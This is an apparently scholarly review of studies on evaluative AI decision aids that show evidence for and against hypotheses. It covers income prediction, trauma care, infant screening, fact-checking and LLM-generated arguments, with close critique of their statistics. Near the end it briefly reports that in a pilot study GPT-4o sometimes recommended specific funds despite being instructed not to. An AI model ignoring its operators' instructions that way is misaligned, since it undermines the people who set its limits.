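Each participant judged only four people and received a fixed £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 based on their Brier score. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25 and get no bonus. The experiment used few cases and a large bonus to imitate the infrequent, important decisions for which Miller designed evaluative AI.

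The aid was a logistic regression that correctly classified 15 of the 20 people in the test pool and had a Brier score of 0.178. Kornowicz used SHAP to sort each person's characteristics into arguments for and against an above-median income. In a pretest, people had struggled with bar charts like those in the house-price study, so he added paragraphs, written by the language model GPT-4o, that described the numbers in words.

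| Group | What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Only the person's characteristics | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | The model's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | Arguments for and against, side by side | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | Both | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | Two buttons, one for each set of arguments | 0.230 | 52 |

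The last group represented evaluative AI. Kornowicz had predicted that it would make the best decisions, take longest and find the task most demanding, but none of these predictions held. The three groups with evidence took significantly longer than the two without it, though the groups did not differ significantly in how much effort they reported.

The differences in Brier score were not significant either, so the order of the groups may be largely chance. But this does not show that the groups performed equally well. The gap between evidence on request and recommendation only is 0.057, about three times its standard error. Most researchers would have called that a clear difference if these had been the only two groups, but it deserves less weight because it is the largest of ten gaps between groups.

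The experiment was also poorly suited to finding a small benefit. Kornowicz recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but the advantage in the house-price study was smaller. Participants made only four estimates each, so their scores also varied more than in the house-price study, which used twelve houses. The experiment could have missed a benefit as small as the one Le and colleagues found, although the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

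### Two buttons and one hypothesis

Of the 91 participants who could request evidence, 57 (63%) opened both sets of arguments for all four people. Most who looked at the evidence opened the two sets within a few seconds of each other. They used the buttons to display everything, not to test an idea they already had.

Miller wanted people to control which hypotheses they explored and when. Participants in this experiment could choose when to look at the arguments, but they had no separate second hypothesis to explore. The only possible answers were an above-median or a below-median income, so any argument against one was an argument for the other.

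The arguments were also hard to combine. In one example, the text lists nine characteristics that count against a higher income and eight that count in favour. It labels their strength with words such as "strong" and "medium" but gives no total. It counts being divorced against the person and being married in the person's favour. A careful reader of both paragraphs would still have to guess whether they amounted to 40% or 70%. People in the recommendation-only group were given the percentage.

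Participants who never pressed a button had the same information as the unaided group, which scored better, so failure to open the evidence does not explain the poor result. If the difference is real, either the evidence misled some of the people who read it or the buttons distracted participants.

Participants also described how they had decided. In the unaided group, 92% mentioned at least one of the person's characteristics, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with an aid. Kornowicz suggests that people with an aid left some of the thinking to it. That is possible, but around half of the people who saw evidence mentioned the AI, which leaves less room in a short answer for characteristics such as age and education.

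### Word puzzles and the threshold for saying yes

Benk and Miller gave 290 people in Britain puzzles in which they had to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some words seemed to belong together but did not. Participants solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The aid used answers that the researchers had generated with GPT-4 and selected so that 70% were right.

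One group worked unaided. Three groups saw the aid's yes-or-no recommendation. One of these saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation and signs of the aid's uncertainty, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The hypothesis-driven group could explore the evidence and the uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, as measured by Brier score. People with the hypothesis-driven aid took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Over 20 puzzles, the difference adds up to about six and a half minutes.

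Benk and Miller then examined which mistakes people made, using signal detection theory. This theory separates how well people can tell "yes" cases from "no" cases and how readily they say yes. The hit rate is the share of puzzles with the theme in which a person says it is there. The false alarm rate is the share of puzzles without the theme in which she says it is there. Two measures combine these rates:

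sensitivity: *d′* = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. Higher sensitivity means a person is better at telling the cases apart. A criterion of zero means she misses themes as often as she reports ones that aren't there. A positive criterion means she needs more evidence to say yes, and a negative one means she needs less.

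| Invented participant | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

These two participants are equally good at telling the puzzles apart. But if half the puzzles contain the theme, the balanced participant gets 84% right and the cautious one 74%.

In the experiment, sensitivity did not differ significantly between groups, but the criterion did. The unaided baseline criterion was 1.16, which is strongly cautious, and the groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes.

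| Group | Change from the unaided baseline | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.97 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | 0.82 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring | −0.21 | 0.95 |
| Hypothesis-driven | −0.09 (not significant) | 1.07 |

People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while the unaided and hypothesis-driven groups did not.

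### Whether a lower threshold does harm

Recommendations moved people towards balance, though every group stayed on the cautious side of zero. Benk and Miller call this shift "hidden bias", which misleadingly suggests that people became worse judges.

Whether that helps depends on how common the themes are. Suppose people have a sensitivity of 1. Without help, they would find 25% of the themes and raise false alarms on 5% of the puzzles that lack one. With explained recommendations, they would find 37% and raise false alarms on 9%. Their accuracy would then rise from 60% to 64% if half the puzzles contain the theme, but fall from 88% to 85% if only one in ten does.

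As a likelihood ratio, with a sensitivity of 1, the criterion means that someone at the unaided baseline says yes only when the evidence is at least 3.2 times (5 decibans) as probable with the theme as without it. Explained recommendations lower that threshold to 2.3 times (3.6 decibans). When the theme is as likely to be present as absent, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, any ratio above 1 justifies a yes. The unaided participants therefore required too much evidence, unless themes were rare or false alarms were worse than misses.

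Benk and Miller are concerned with harmful false alarms. Their paper opens with two forensic analysts who identify suspects, work in which a lower threshold would mean more false accusations. But the people who lowered their thresholds in the experiment had just received feedback on ten puzzles, and people who miss many themes learn from feedback to say yes more often. Some of the shift may have been sensible learning, although it is then unclear why the unaided group did not learn the same thing.

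Benk and Miller compared the two designs only indirectly, by measuring each group's criterion against the unaided group's. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the two groups differ. The recommendation and hypothesis-driven groups differ by 0.10. Each group's change has a standard error of about 0.06, and the standard error of the difference between two aided groups should be similar, so this difference is about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off for significance. The explained-recommendation and hypothesis-driven groups differ by 0.25, which is more than four standard errors. There is therefore good evidence that explained recommendations lower people's thresholds more than hypothesis-driven support does, but only weak evidence that recommendations alone do.

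Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their evidence is that participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ. This shows only that knowledgeable participants were about as cautious as others overall. To test susceptibility, they would need to check whether recommendations shifted both groups' criterion by the same amount. The "experts" were also members of the public who were good at word puzzles, not professionals making decisions in their own field.

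### Why the results differ

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz | Benk and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Price class of a house | Income above or below the median | Theme present or absent |
| Possible answers | Three | Two | Two |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 | 20, half of them with feedback |
| Model right in | 50% of cases | 75% | 70% |
| Recommendation | A price class, with its evidence | A probability | Yes or no |
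| First view of the hypothesis-driven aid | Evidence about "low", with a menu for the others | Two unopened sets of arguments | Tools for exploring the evidence |
| Brier score compared with recommendations | Better | Worse, but not significantly | No significant difference |
| Extra time | None detected | 10 seconds per estimate | 20 seconds per puzzle |

Differences in model accuracy could explain much of the disagreement. When there are only two answers, anyone who avoids the wrong one gives the right one, so the best-case calculation applies. If participants in the other two experiments had changed their behaviour exactly as the house-price participants did, the hypothesis-driven aid would have gained 0.2 percentage points with a model that is right 75% of the time and 1.5 points with one that is right 70% of the time. Neither experiment could have detected gains that small. The fishing-vessel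 study, where evidence sometimes beat a plain answer, also used a program that was wrong half the time.

The recommendations also differed between the studies, which favoured hypothesis-driven support in the house-price study. Le and colleagues' recommendation named a price class but gave no confidence, so only the hypothesis-driven group could see that "low" and "medium" were nearly tied. The income model gave a probability, which was what participants had to supply, and copying it would have scored 0.178. Bansal and colleagues had already found that a confidence percentage helped people as much as any explanation. The benefit in the house-price study may therefore have come from showing the model's uncertainty, which a recommendation can also do. A group that saw the probabilities of all three classes would have tested this.

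An evaluative aid also has more ways to help when there are three possible answers, because a person may neglect one of them or settle on "low" without noticing that "medium" fits nearly as well. A study with a yes-or-no question cannot test whether hypothesis-driven support prevents these mistakes. Kornowicz recommends testing decisions with more than two answers.

He also pointed out that the house-price display showed the evidence about "low" first, which could have anchored people to that class. His own aid avoided this by showing nothing until people asked. But his participants did better on average when both sets of arguments were already on the screen (0.185, compared with 0.230 on request), although this gap too could be partly chance. Requiring people to ask for evidence may protect their control over it but lead them to use it less, as happened with the diagnostic programs that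 doctors had to decide to consult.

Higher stakes do not explain the better result in the house-price study, which offered £2 for the whole set of houses, while the income study offered up to £1.50 per estimate. Larger bonuses might have encouraged people to read the evidence more closely, but 37% of those who had to request it still did not always open both sets of arguments. Bonuses of this size are not comparable to what is at stake for a doctor or patient.

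The two studies' results on time may differ less than they appear to. If people in the house-price study had spent 10 extra seconds on each house, as the income group did on each estimate, their total time would have risen by two minutes. Completion times varied so much between participants that the study could easily have missed an average difference of that size. Hypothesis-driven support probably takes longer, and Le and colleagues' result is too imprecise to rule that out.

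In all three experiments, participants had no information that the model lacked: both had six features of a house, 20 characteristics of a person, or 16 words. Participants could beat the model only by weighing the same facts better. A doctor can also use information that a model may lack. She can see that a patient's legs are swollen because he has been standing all day, or hear him mention a long flight, and she has treated similar patients.

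## Studies with clinicians and in fact-checking, 2025–2026

Unlike volunteers guessing house prices, clinicians have expert knowledge of the task and can examine the patient themselves. Studies of clinicians are few and small, and the most direct one put them in an emergency, where they had little time to read evidence. The fact-checking experiments still used paid online workers, but one gave them a real job, checking what a chatbot had told its users.

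### Two minutes to decide on a transfusion

When a badly injured child arrives by ambulance, the trauma team must quickly decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with doctors at Children's National Hospital in Washington to design a display to help with this decision. They tested it on 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American hospital systems. Of the 35, 22 were still in training.

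Each participant listened to 12 cases while a countdown ran. The researchers chose cases from hospital records for which a statistical model's estimate left it uncertain whether the patient needed blood or surgery. Each recording lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish answering. They had no aid in three cases. In another three, they saw a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them. In the remaining six, they saw the same display, which also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the system and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

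With information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no aid, a significant difference. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could easily be chance. These results do not show that the information was useless without the recommendation. The two aided conditions did not differ significantly, and the information-only condition had half as many decisions (204 against 408). The plausible range for its odds ratio was 0.79 to 1.98, so information alone could have been harmful or helped as much as information with recommendations.

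The timing of the answers raises another doubt. Until the recording ended, the two displays were identical.

| Share of final answers that were right | Answer given during the recording | Answer given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

In the recommendation condition, participants gave about 330 of their 408 final answers before any recommendation appeared, so the recommendations could not have improved those answers. Yet 64% of them were right, nine percentage points more than in the information-only condition, where participants saw the same display. Part of the gap arises because answers that people corrected after seeing the recommendation are counted with the later answers. There were only 16 such corrections, though, and counting them as early mistakes lowers the 64% to about 61%. The remaining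 difference may be due to chance, so the recommendations probably had a smaller effect than the odds ratio of 1.80 suggests.

Of the 71 wrong recommendations that participants stayed to see, only two led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one. Mastrianni and colleagues think the recommendations worked like cognitive forcing, since most participants had already decided and used the advice as a check. One emergency physician found the advice useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think.

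### A summary with no hypotheses in it

The information display counted abnormalities and used colour to show changes in the vital signs, but it did not show evidence for and against an intervention. The researchers had drawn a version that did, inspired by Miller, with the findings that favoured an intervention on one side and the findings against it on the other. They chose the final design because six of the nine emergency physicians who saw mock-ups preferred the ones that marked abnormal values and showed how the values were changing.

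Such a summary leaves out most of what a hypothesis-driven aid provides. It shows a doctor that a child's blood pressure is low and falling, but not how strongly that favours a transfusion or which normal findings count against one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Miller's proposal. The physicians' choice of mock-up is more informative, because it suggests that a two-column layout does not suit a room where people glance at a screen while treating a child.

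The summary also contained only information the participants had just heard, though several used it to catch findings they had forgotten or overlooked. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a better display would list the important findings the team has not yet collected, as Quick Medical Reference did for a suspected diagnosis in the 1980s.

Participants worried less about the summary than about the recommendations. A surgical resident called the summary "pretty objective", and few participants mentioned that it might mislead them. But the designer of a summary chooses which findings to include, and another resident pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong one. Removing the recommendation may therefore make people less critical of the remaining information.

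The doctors disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. In a survey before the design work, 17 of 19 physicians thought that the system should recommend an intervention. One interviewee said that seeing a medium risk would make them wonder "is it recommended, or is it not?" After the experiment, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some feared legal trouble if a hospital's records showed that they had overruled the system. An aid that makes no recommendation avoids that problem, whether or not it improves accuracy.

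### Replaying the video

Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following clinicians at a hospital in Trondheim who screen infants for cerebral palsy by watching how the infants move. This skill takes years to learn, and the clinicians find it hard to put into words. Researchers at the hospital and its university had trained a model to estimate an infant's risk from a three-minute video, and three clinicians tried it on nine infants. Because the system was still experimental, the developers could show its score only after the clinicians had decided what to do next.

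The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but got no useful answer. They then showed the clinicians only the score and waited for questions. The first infant's score was 1%, the clinicians agreed with it, and nobody asked anything. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians had been slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see the information the model had used.

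The developers got the idea for a graph of the model's risk estimates from watching the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician had noticed a worrying movement that her two colleagues had missed, so she replayed ten seconds of video and pointed at the screen until they saw it too. The graph showed the estimate for each five-second stretch, which let clinicians go straight to the parts that had raised the score. For the third infant, which scored 8%, they replayed the last half-minute and found a clenched fist, which they judged to be harmless on its own.

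The model gave the eighth infant a risk of 76%, while the clinicians had judged the risk low. One clinician said her first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant further, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues regard the graph as a form of evaluative AI, but it fits only loosely, because the clinicians saw the model's answer and the graph listed no evidence against it. The system resembles the kind of cognitive forcing in which people give their own answer before seeing the model's, combined with an explanation that directs them to the evidence. The clinicians still had to judge that evidence themselves, which is the part closest to Miller's idea. A clinician who replays five seconds of video can decide whether the movement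 is a sign of cerebral palsy without knowing how the model works.

Replaying videos takes time, so the system may disappoint hospitals that buy it to save time. Sporsem and colleagues also warn of an illusion of understanding. A clinician who finds a clenched fist in a high-risk stretch may assume the model reacted to the fist, when it may have reacted to something else. If she then trusts the model as she would a colleague, she may blame herself whenever her assessment differs from the model's, as the clinician did with the eighth infant.

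The study followed nine children and did not report which of them turned out to have cerebral palsy, so it shows that the clinicians used the graph but not whether it improved their judgement. Two of its authors also took part in it as subjects, and one of them may profit if the system reaches the market.

Skin specialists can check evidence in a similar way, because they have the image in front of them. In *Domain 2*, the online protocol for a skin-cancer study by Le and colleagues, participants make diagnoses with both a recommendation-driven and a hypothesis-driven interface. They then compare the two on four scales, from −5 (recommendation-driven is best) to +5 (hypothesis-driven is best). In an interview afterwards, the researchers ask whether participants looked at the weights of evidence and whether they used anything they had found in the image themselves.

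The last question matters because the program's evidence is limited to seven visual concepts. Three are kinds of irregular pigmentation, two of which have the same name, and another is hair. If the three pigmentation concepts respond to the same dark patch, adding their weights will count the patch more than once. A specialist may notice this by looking at the image, but a beginner probably won't. The scales record participants' opinions, so they cannot show which display leads to better diagnoses.

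### Fact-checking with the verdict removed

The best result so far for showing evidence and hiding the answer came from a fact-checking study. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Trained raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers built a fact-checking model that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

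The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time. But nearly half of the model's mistakes were on 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore proposed letting the model decide the other sentences and leaving these 280 to people. They tested nine ways of helping workers, each with a different group of about 70, against a group without help.

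| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

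(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.) Workers who saw the verdict and the reasoning gained the most accuracy when the model was right and lost a lot when it was wrong. Showing only quotations produced a smaller gain when the model was right and no detectable harm when it was wrong. The quotation-only display was the only one of the nine that significantly raised overall accuracy.

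The quotations came from a run of the model that had reached its usual verdict, so this was an explanation-only display. That kind of display did badly in the house-price experiment because people could not tell which price the chart supported. Quotations can be easier to interpret. If the sentence is "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" and the quotation from a nutrition database gives the amount per 100 grams, a reader can see which way the evidence points.

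This may also be why the quotations did no harm when the model was wrong. A model can find the right passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Its reasoning then leads readers to the same mistake, while those who read only the passage may still reach the right conclusion. Jain and colleagues raise this possibility, though they did not check whether the quotations behind the wrong verdicts were sound.

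The display with the lowest score, 64.9%, was in one respect the closest to Miller's proposal, because it set out a case that the sentence was accurate beside a case that it was inaccurate. Workers did significantly worse with this display than with a few unsorted quotations alone, but not significantly worse than with no help. This was not a fair test of plain evidence on both sides, because the opposing cases included the model's reasoning and verdicts. They also doubled the amount of text, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue a side it disagreed with.

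The table also gives a rough idea of when to hide the verdict. Adding the reasoning and verdict to the quotations gained about 7 points when the model was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong, so the two displays would do equally well with a model that was right about 74% of the time. That is close to the 76% estimated from the house-price experiment in the case most favourable to the hypothesis-driven display. People may behave differently on easier sentences, but both estimates suggest hiding the answer only where the model is often wrong. Choosing sentences by the model's confidence, as the researchers did, is a practical way to find those cases.

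### Workers who no longer needed the evidence

The benefit could be due to chance, since it was the only significant result (p = 0.023) among nine comparisons with the unaided group. When the researchers offered new groups a bonus for correct answers, accuracy was 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without help, and the difference was no longer significant.

The researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy over all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer helped, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than they were without help. The workers had presumably learned to find and judge sources themselves, so the model's quotations added little.

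Practice may also explain part of the study's best overall result. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the model decided the sentences on which its confidence was high and a majority vote of workers with quotations decided the rest. It was 89.3% with unaided workers and 87.7% with the model alone. But the researchers ran the unaided version first, and some of the workers who later received quotations had taken part before. In the final round, the combination reached 90.3% with practised workers who had no quotations. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain on new sentences may be smaller.

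### Opening the documents

Evidence helps only if people read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how often people do. They gave 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that workers could click to open. Some workers also saw a written explanation. For each claim, all workers chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research.

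Of these workers, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In Kornowicz's income study, a similar share opened both sets of arguments every time. In earlier experiments that linked to outside websites, people had clicked on a source no more than about 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues attribute much of the difference to convenience, because their documents opened beside the claim. Explanations made workers less likely to open every document, with 83% doing so when they had no explanation, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People who trusted the model more also relied less on the documents.

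Workers used the model's verdict on 73% of the claims where it was right and 36% of those where it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no difference. Rejecting a verdict was easy here because workers who were unsure could ask for more research without having to find the right answer, so the 36% is less reassuring than it looks beside the results for explained recommendations. The experiment cannot show how much the documents helped, because workers could always see the verdict and open the documents.

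The pilot work is more informative about how people use evidence on its own. The researchers first asked volunteers whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The volunteers read the documents and largely ignored the model. To make people consider its output, the researchers changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim. People with enough time seemed to manage with the evidence alone, at least for short claims with two relevant documents.

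Workers could still misjudge the quality of the evidence. The researchers had removed source names to prevent bias, and workers complained that they could not fully trust documents without them. Some guessed at reliability from the writing style, especially from whether the text contained statistics. Designers who want people to weigh evidence therefore have to say where it came from, because otherwise a false claim with a number in it may look stronger than a true claim without one.

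### When the evidence adds something

Information alone helped the inexperienced fact-checkers but did not clearly help the trauma doctors, and one obvious difference between the two groups is time. The fact-checkers in Jain's main experiments took about four minutes on each sentence. The trauma doctors had two minutes to answer questions about five possible interventions, and they gave about half of their first answers before hearing what the examination had found. The few who waited until the end of the recording were right more often with the information display (65%) than without it (55%), but this is only a hint because the doctors chose when to answer.

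Practised fact-checkers stopped benefiting because the quotations gave them less information that they could not find themselves. Time does not explain the change, since they worked at nearly the same pace. The trauma display had the same weakness from the start, because it showed doctors what they had just heard. An aid that finds evidence is more useful than one that rearranges it, and most useful to people who are slow or poor at finding evidence themselves.

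Fok and Weld's condition that people can check the answer matters here too. People can often use a quotation to check whether a sentence is accurate, and a clinician trained to recognise cerebral palsy can judge five seconds of video. Low blood pressure is just as easy to confirm, but this does not settle whether a child needs a transfusion. The breathless man falls between these cases. If an aid finds his recent operation in a record the doctor has not opened, she learns something new, but she still has to judge how much it raises the odds of a clot.

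## Language models that write the evidence for and against

A language model can explain in writing what the breathless man's recent operation means for any diagnosis the doctor types in. By contrast, EvaSkan covers only seven skin conditions, and INTERNIST-1 took 15 person-years of work to cover about 500 diseases. With a language model, the doctor can paste in her notes, name a diagnosis such as an embolism, a cracked rib or a panic attack, and a few seconds later read a paragraph for it and another against it. She also skips most of the data entry that put doctors off the programs of the 1980s.

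In exchange, the doctor gives up the calculation. A weight of evidence comes from counts of patients, or at least from a formula that someone can inspect. When a language model writes "strongly suggests", there is no guarantee that the phrase is based on a count. For a patient whose starting odds of an embolism are 1 to 9, reading the phrase as a likelihood ratio of 3 gives a 25% chance of an embolism, and reading it as a ratio of 30 gives a 77% chance. The model can use the same phrase for a finding with either ratio, or for one that the patient doesn't have.

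### Asking for each side separately

The simplest method uses two prompts, one asking for the case for a hypothesis and the other for the case against it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to fact-checking. For each claim, a search program found the ten most relevant paragraphs in Wikipedia. The researchers gave these to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked it to explain why the claim was true. In a second prompt, they gave it the same paragraphs and asked why the claim was false. Readers saw the two answers side by side.

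When the researchers asked for a single verdict, the model was right on 59.5% of claims without the source paragraphs and 78.0% with them. With the paragraphs, its accuracy was 80.4% when they contained every sentence needed to settle the claim and 67.6% when something was missing.

A model can also sort sources instead of arguing from them. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a clinical tool by Yang and colleagues in which a language model searched the biomedical literature for evidence for and against a machine's suggestions. In a display of this kind, the program searches first, the model labels each passage as for, against or neither, and the reader sees the passages. If no passage counts against the hypothesis, the "against" column can stay empty. The result still depends on the search terms, since a search for "embolism after surgery"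 will mostly return articles that link the two.

### Giving each argument a score

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, took up Miller's idea of arguments on both sides and attached numbers to them. Their program judges a claim in three steps:

1. It instructs a language model to write one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may return "N/A" if it has no valid and convincing argument for a side.
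2. It instructs the model, in a separate prompt, to rate from 0% to 100% how compelling each argument is.
3. It combines the ratings with DF-QuAD, the argument-graph formula from the embolism example, and calls the claim true if the score is above 0.5.

The program can repeat the first two steps on the arguments themselves, which produces arguments for and against each argument.

In one example, the model rated its argument for the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works at 85% and its argument against at 70%. That lead of 0.15 would have raised a neutral starting score of 0.5 to only 0.575. Freedman and colleagues report a final score of 0.75, which implies a starting score of about 0.71. In this version of the method, the starting score is the model's own confidence in the claim before it considers any arguments, so the arguments added only about 0.04.

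The accuracy figures show how much the starting score matters. Half the claims in each set were true, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model and type of claim | Asked directly | Arguments only, neutral start | Arguments plus the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, general knowledge | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical exam | 74% | 62% | 71% |
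| GPT-4o, medical exam | 85% | 74% | 83% |

On the medical claims, GPT-4o was 35 points better than guessing when asked directly, but only 24 points better when its answer depended solely on its arguments and their ratings, a loss of nearly a third of its advantage. Hypothesis-driven support shows the reader the arguments without the verdict, so she has only the less accurate source to go on. Her own judgment of the arguments might be better than the ratings, but Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested the method with people.

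The ratings are also a poor substitute for likelihood ratios. Under the prompt, a single number covers both whether an argument is true and how well it supports the claim. "The patient has a fast heart rate, which is common with an embolism" is true and relevant, and could be rated 90%, although a fast heart rate is also common with worsening heart failure.

The method lets a user correct the result. In one case the program had wrongly called a claim false, and lowering the rating of a badly reasoned argument against it from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the verdict. Freedman and colleagues also proved that raising the rating of an argument for a claim can never lower the claim's score, but this would be true even if every rating were wrong.

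### Readers who saw both sides

Si and colleagues tested their paired paragraphs on 80 online workers, in five groups of 16. Each worker judged 20 claims from a collection that people had written to fool one another. The table separates the claims that the model's single verdict got right (78% of the set) from those it got wrong.

| What workers saw | Accuracy, model right | Accuracy, model wrong |
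|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

Explanations for both sides reversed the loss of accuracy that a wrong verdict caused, but they lowered accuracy by 14 points when the verdict was right. Weighted by how often the model was right, accuracy with both sides was about 69%, compared with 74% for the explained verdict and 73% for the Wikipedia paragraphs. Workers spent two and a half minutes per claim with the paragraphs and one minute with the explained verdict.

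By these figures, the two-sided display would beat the explained verdict only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. The plain paragraphs would beat the explained verdict if the model were right less than about 70% of the time, close to the break-even points from the house-price and fact-checking experiments. These estimates are rough because the groups were small and each worker saw only four or five claims on which the model was wrong. They are consistent with Jain and colleagues' later result, in which opposing cases from a much newer model did worse than a few quotations.

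### Analyses that an algorithm selected

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, still showed people a recommendation, and studied how adding written analysis affected its use. People predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional classifier made the recommendations and was right in 76% of the income cases and 62% of the reoffending cases. GPT-4 wrote a sentence or two about each of the person's characteristics, for example that ten years of education made a high income less likely.

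In an experiment with 284 people, these analyses did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time. This may be partly because GPT-4, which wrote the analyses, was not good at making the predictions itself. When Li and colleagues tested it, it was right on only 59% of incomes and 56% of defendants. Its analyses were plausible guesses about the reasons for a more accurate program's predictions.

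In a follow-up with 844 people, an algorithm chose which analyses to show. It predicted what the person would decide alone, combined that with the classifier's recommendation to get a target answer, and picked the analyses most likely to move the person towards the target. It stopped when more text would not help. People who saw the chosen analyses made more accurate predictions on both tasks than people who saw analyses in random order. They also followed fewer wrong recommendations and read about three analyses per case instead of nearly five.

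The algorithm did this by showing mostly one side. About two-thirds of the selected analyses supported the recommendation when it matched the target, but only 11% to 15% did when it didn't match. Li and colleagues warn that someone could set a different target, such as pushing judges towards harsher decisions about a particular group. A display with no recommendation carries the same risk. If a model writes twenty findings about an embolism and the screen has room for six, whoever chooses the six has much of the influence a recommendation would have, and the reader can't see that influence.

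### Comments on the user's own reasoning

Reicherts and colleagues had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, manage an imaginary portfolio of funds with two assistants, using each once. One assistant recommended what to buy and sell. With the other, participants first wrote down their plan and reasons, and GPT-4o then inserted comments into the text that pointed out gaps and further factors to consider. This second assistant is a critiquing system that accepts ordinary prose, whereas ONCOCIN needed drug doses and protocols.

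| Result | Comments on own plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 17.5 | 8.6 |
| Final trades traceable to the assistant | 23% | 45% |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Felt they gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Confident, before seeing the outcome | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied, after seeing the outcome | 67% | 43% |

Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. The comments may have slightly improved the spread of investments across countries, but the number of countries varied so much between people that the difference means little. The recommendations did slightly better at spreading money across industries. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, adds that people tended to blame the recommending assistant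 for bad outcomes and to see decisions made with the commenting assistant as their own. It suggests that help works best when someone has a rough idea and is still working out the pros and cons.

The experiment also showed that it is hard to keep a language model from making recommendations. In the pilot study, the model sometimes named specific funds to buy even though the researchers had instructed it not to.

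### Lists of diagnoses for clinicians

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) tested a Google model tuned on medical text. Twenty American internists worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two to a case. Both first listed possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works. The other could use these and also question the model. The suggested first question asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

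| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Internist alone | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Internist with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Internist with the model | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| Model alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Internists with the model did much better than they had alone, but those who took a second look with a search engine gained more than half as much. Both groups took just over seven minutes per case with their aid. The 1999 trial of QMR and Iliad had no such comparison group.

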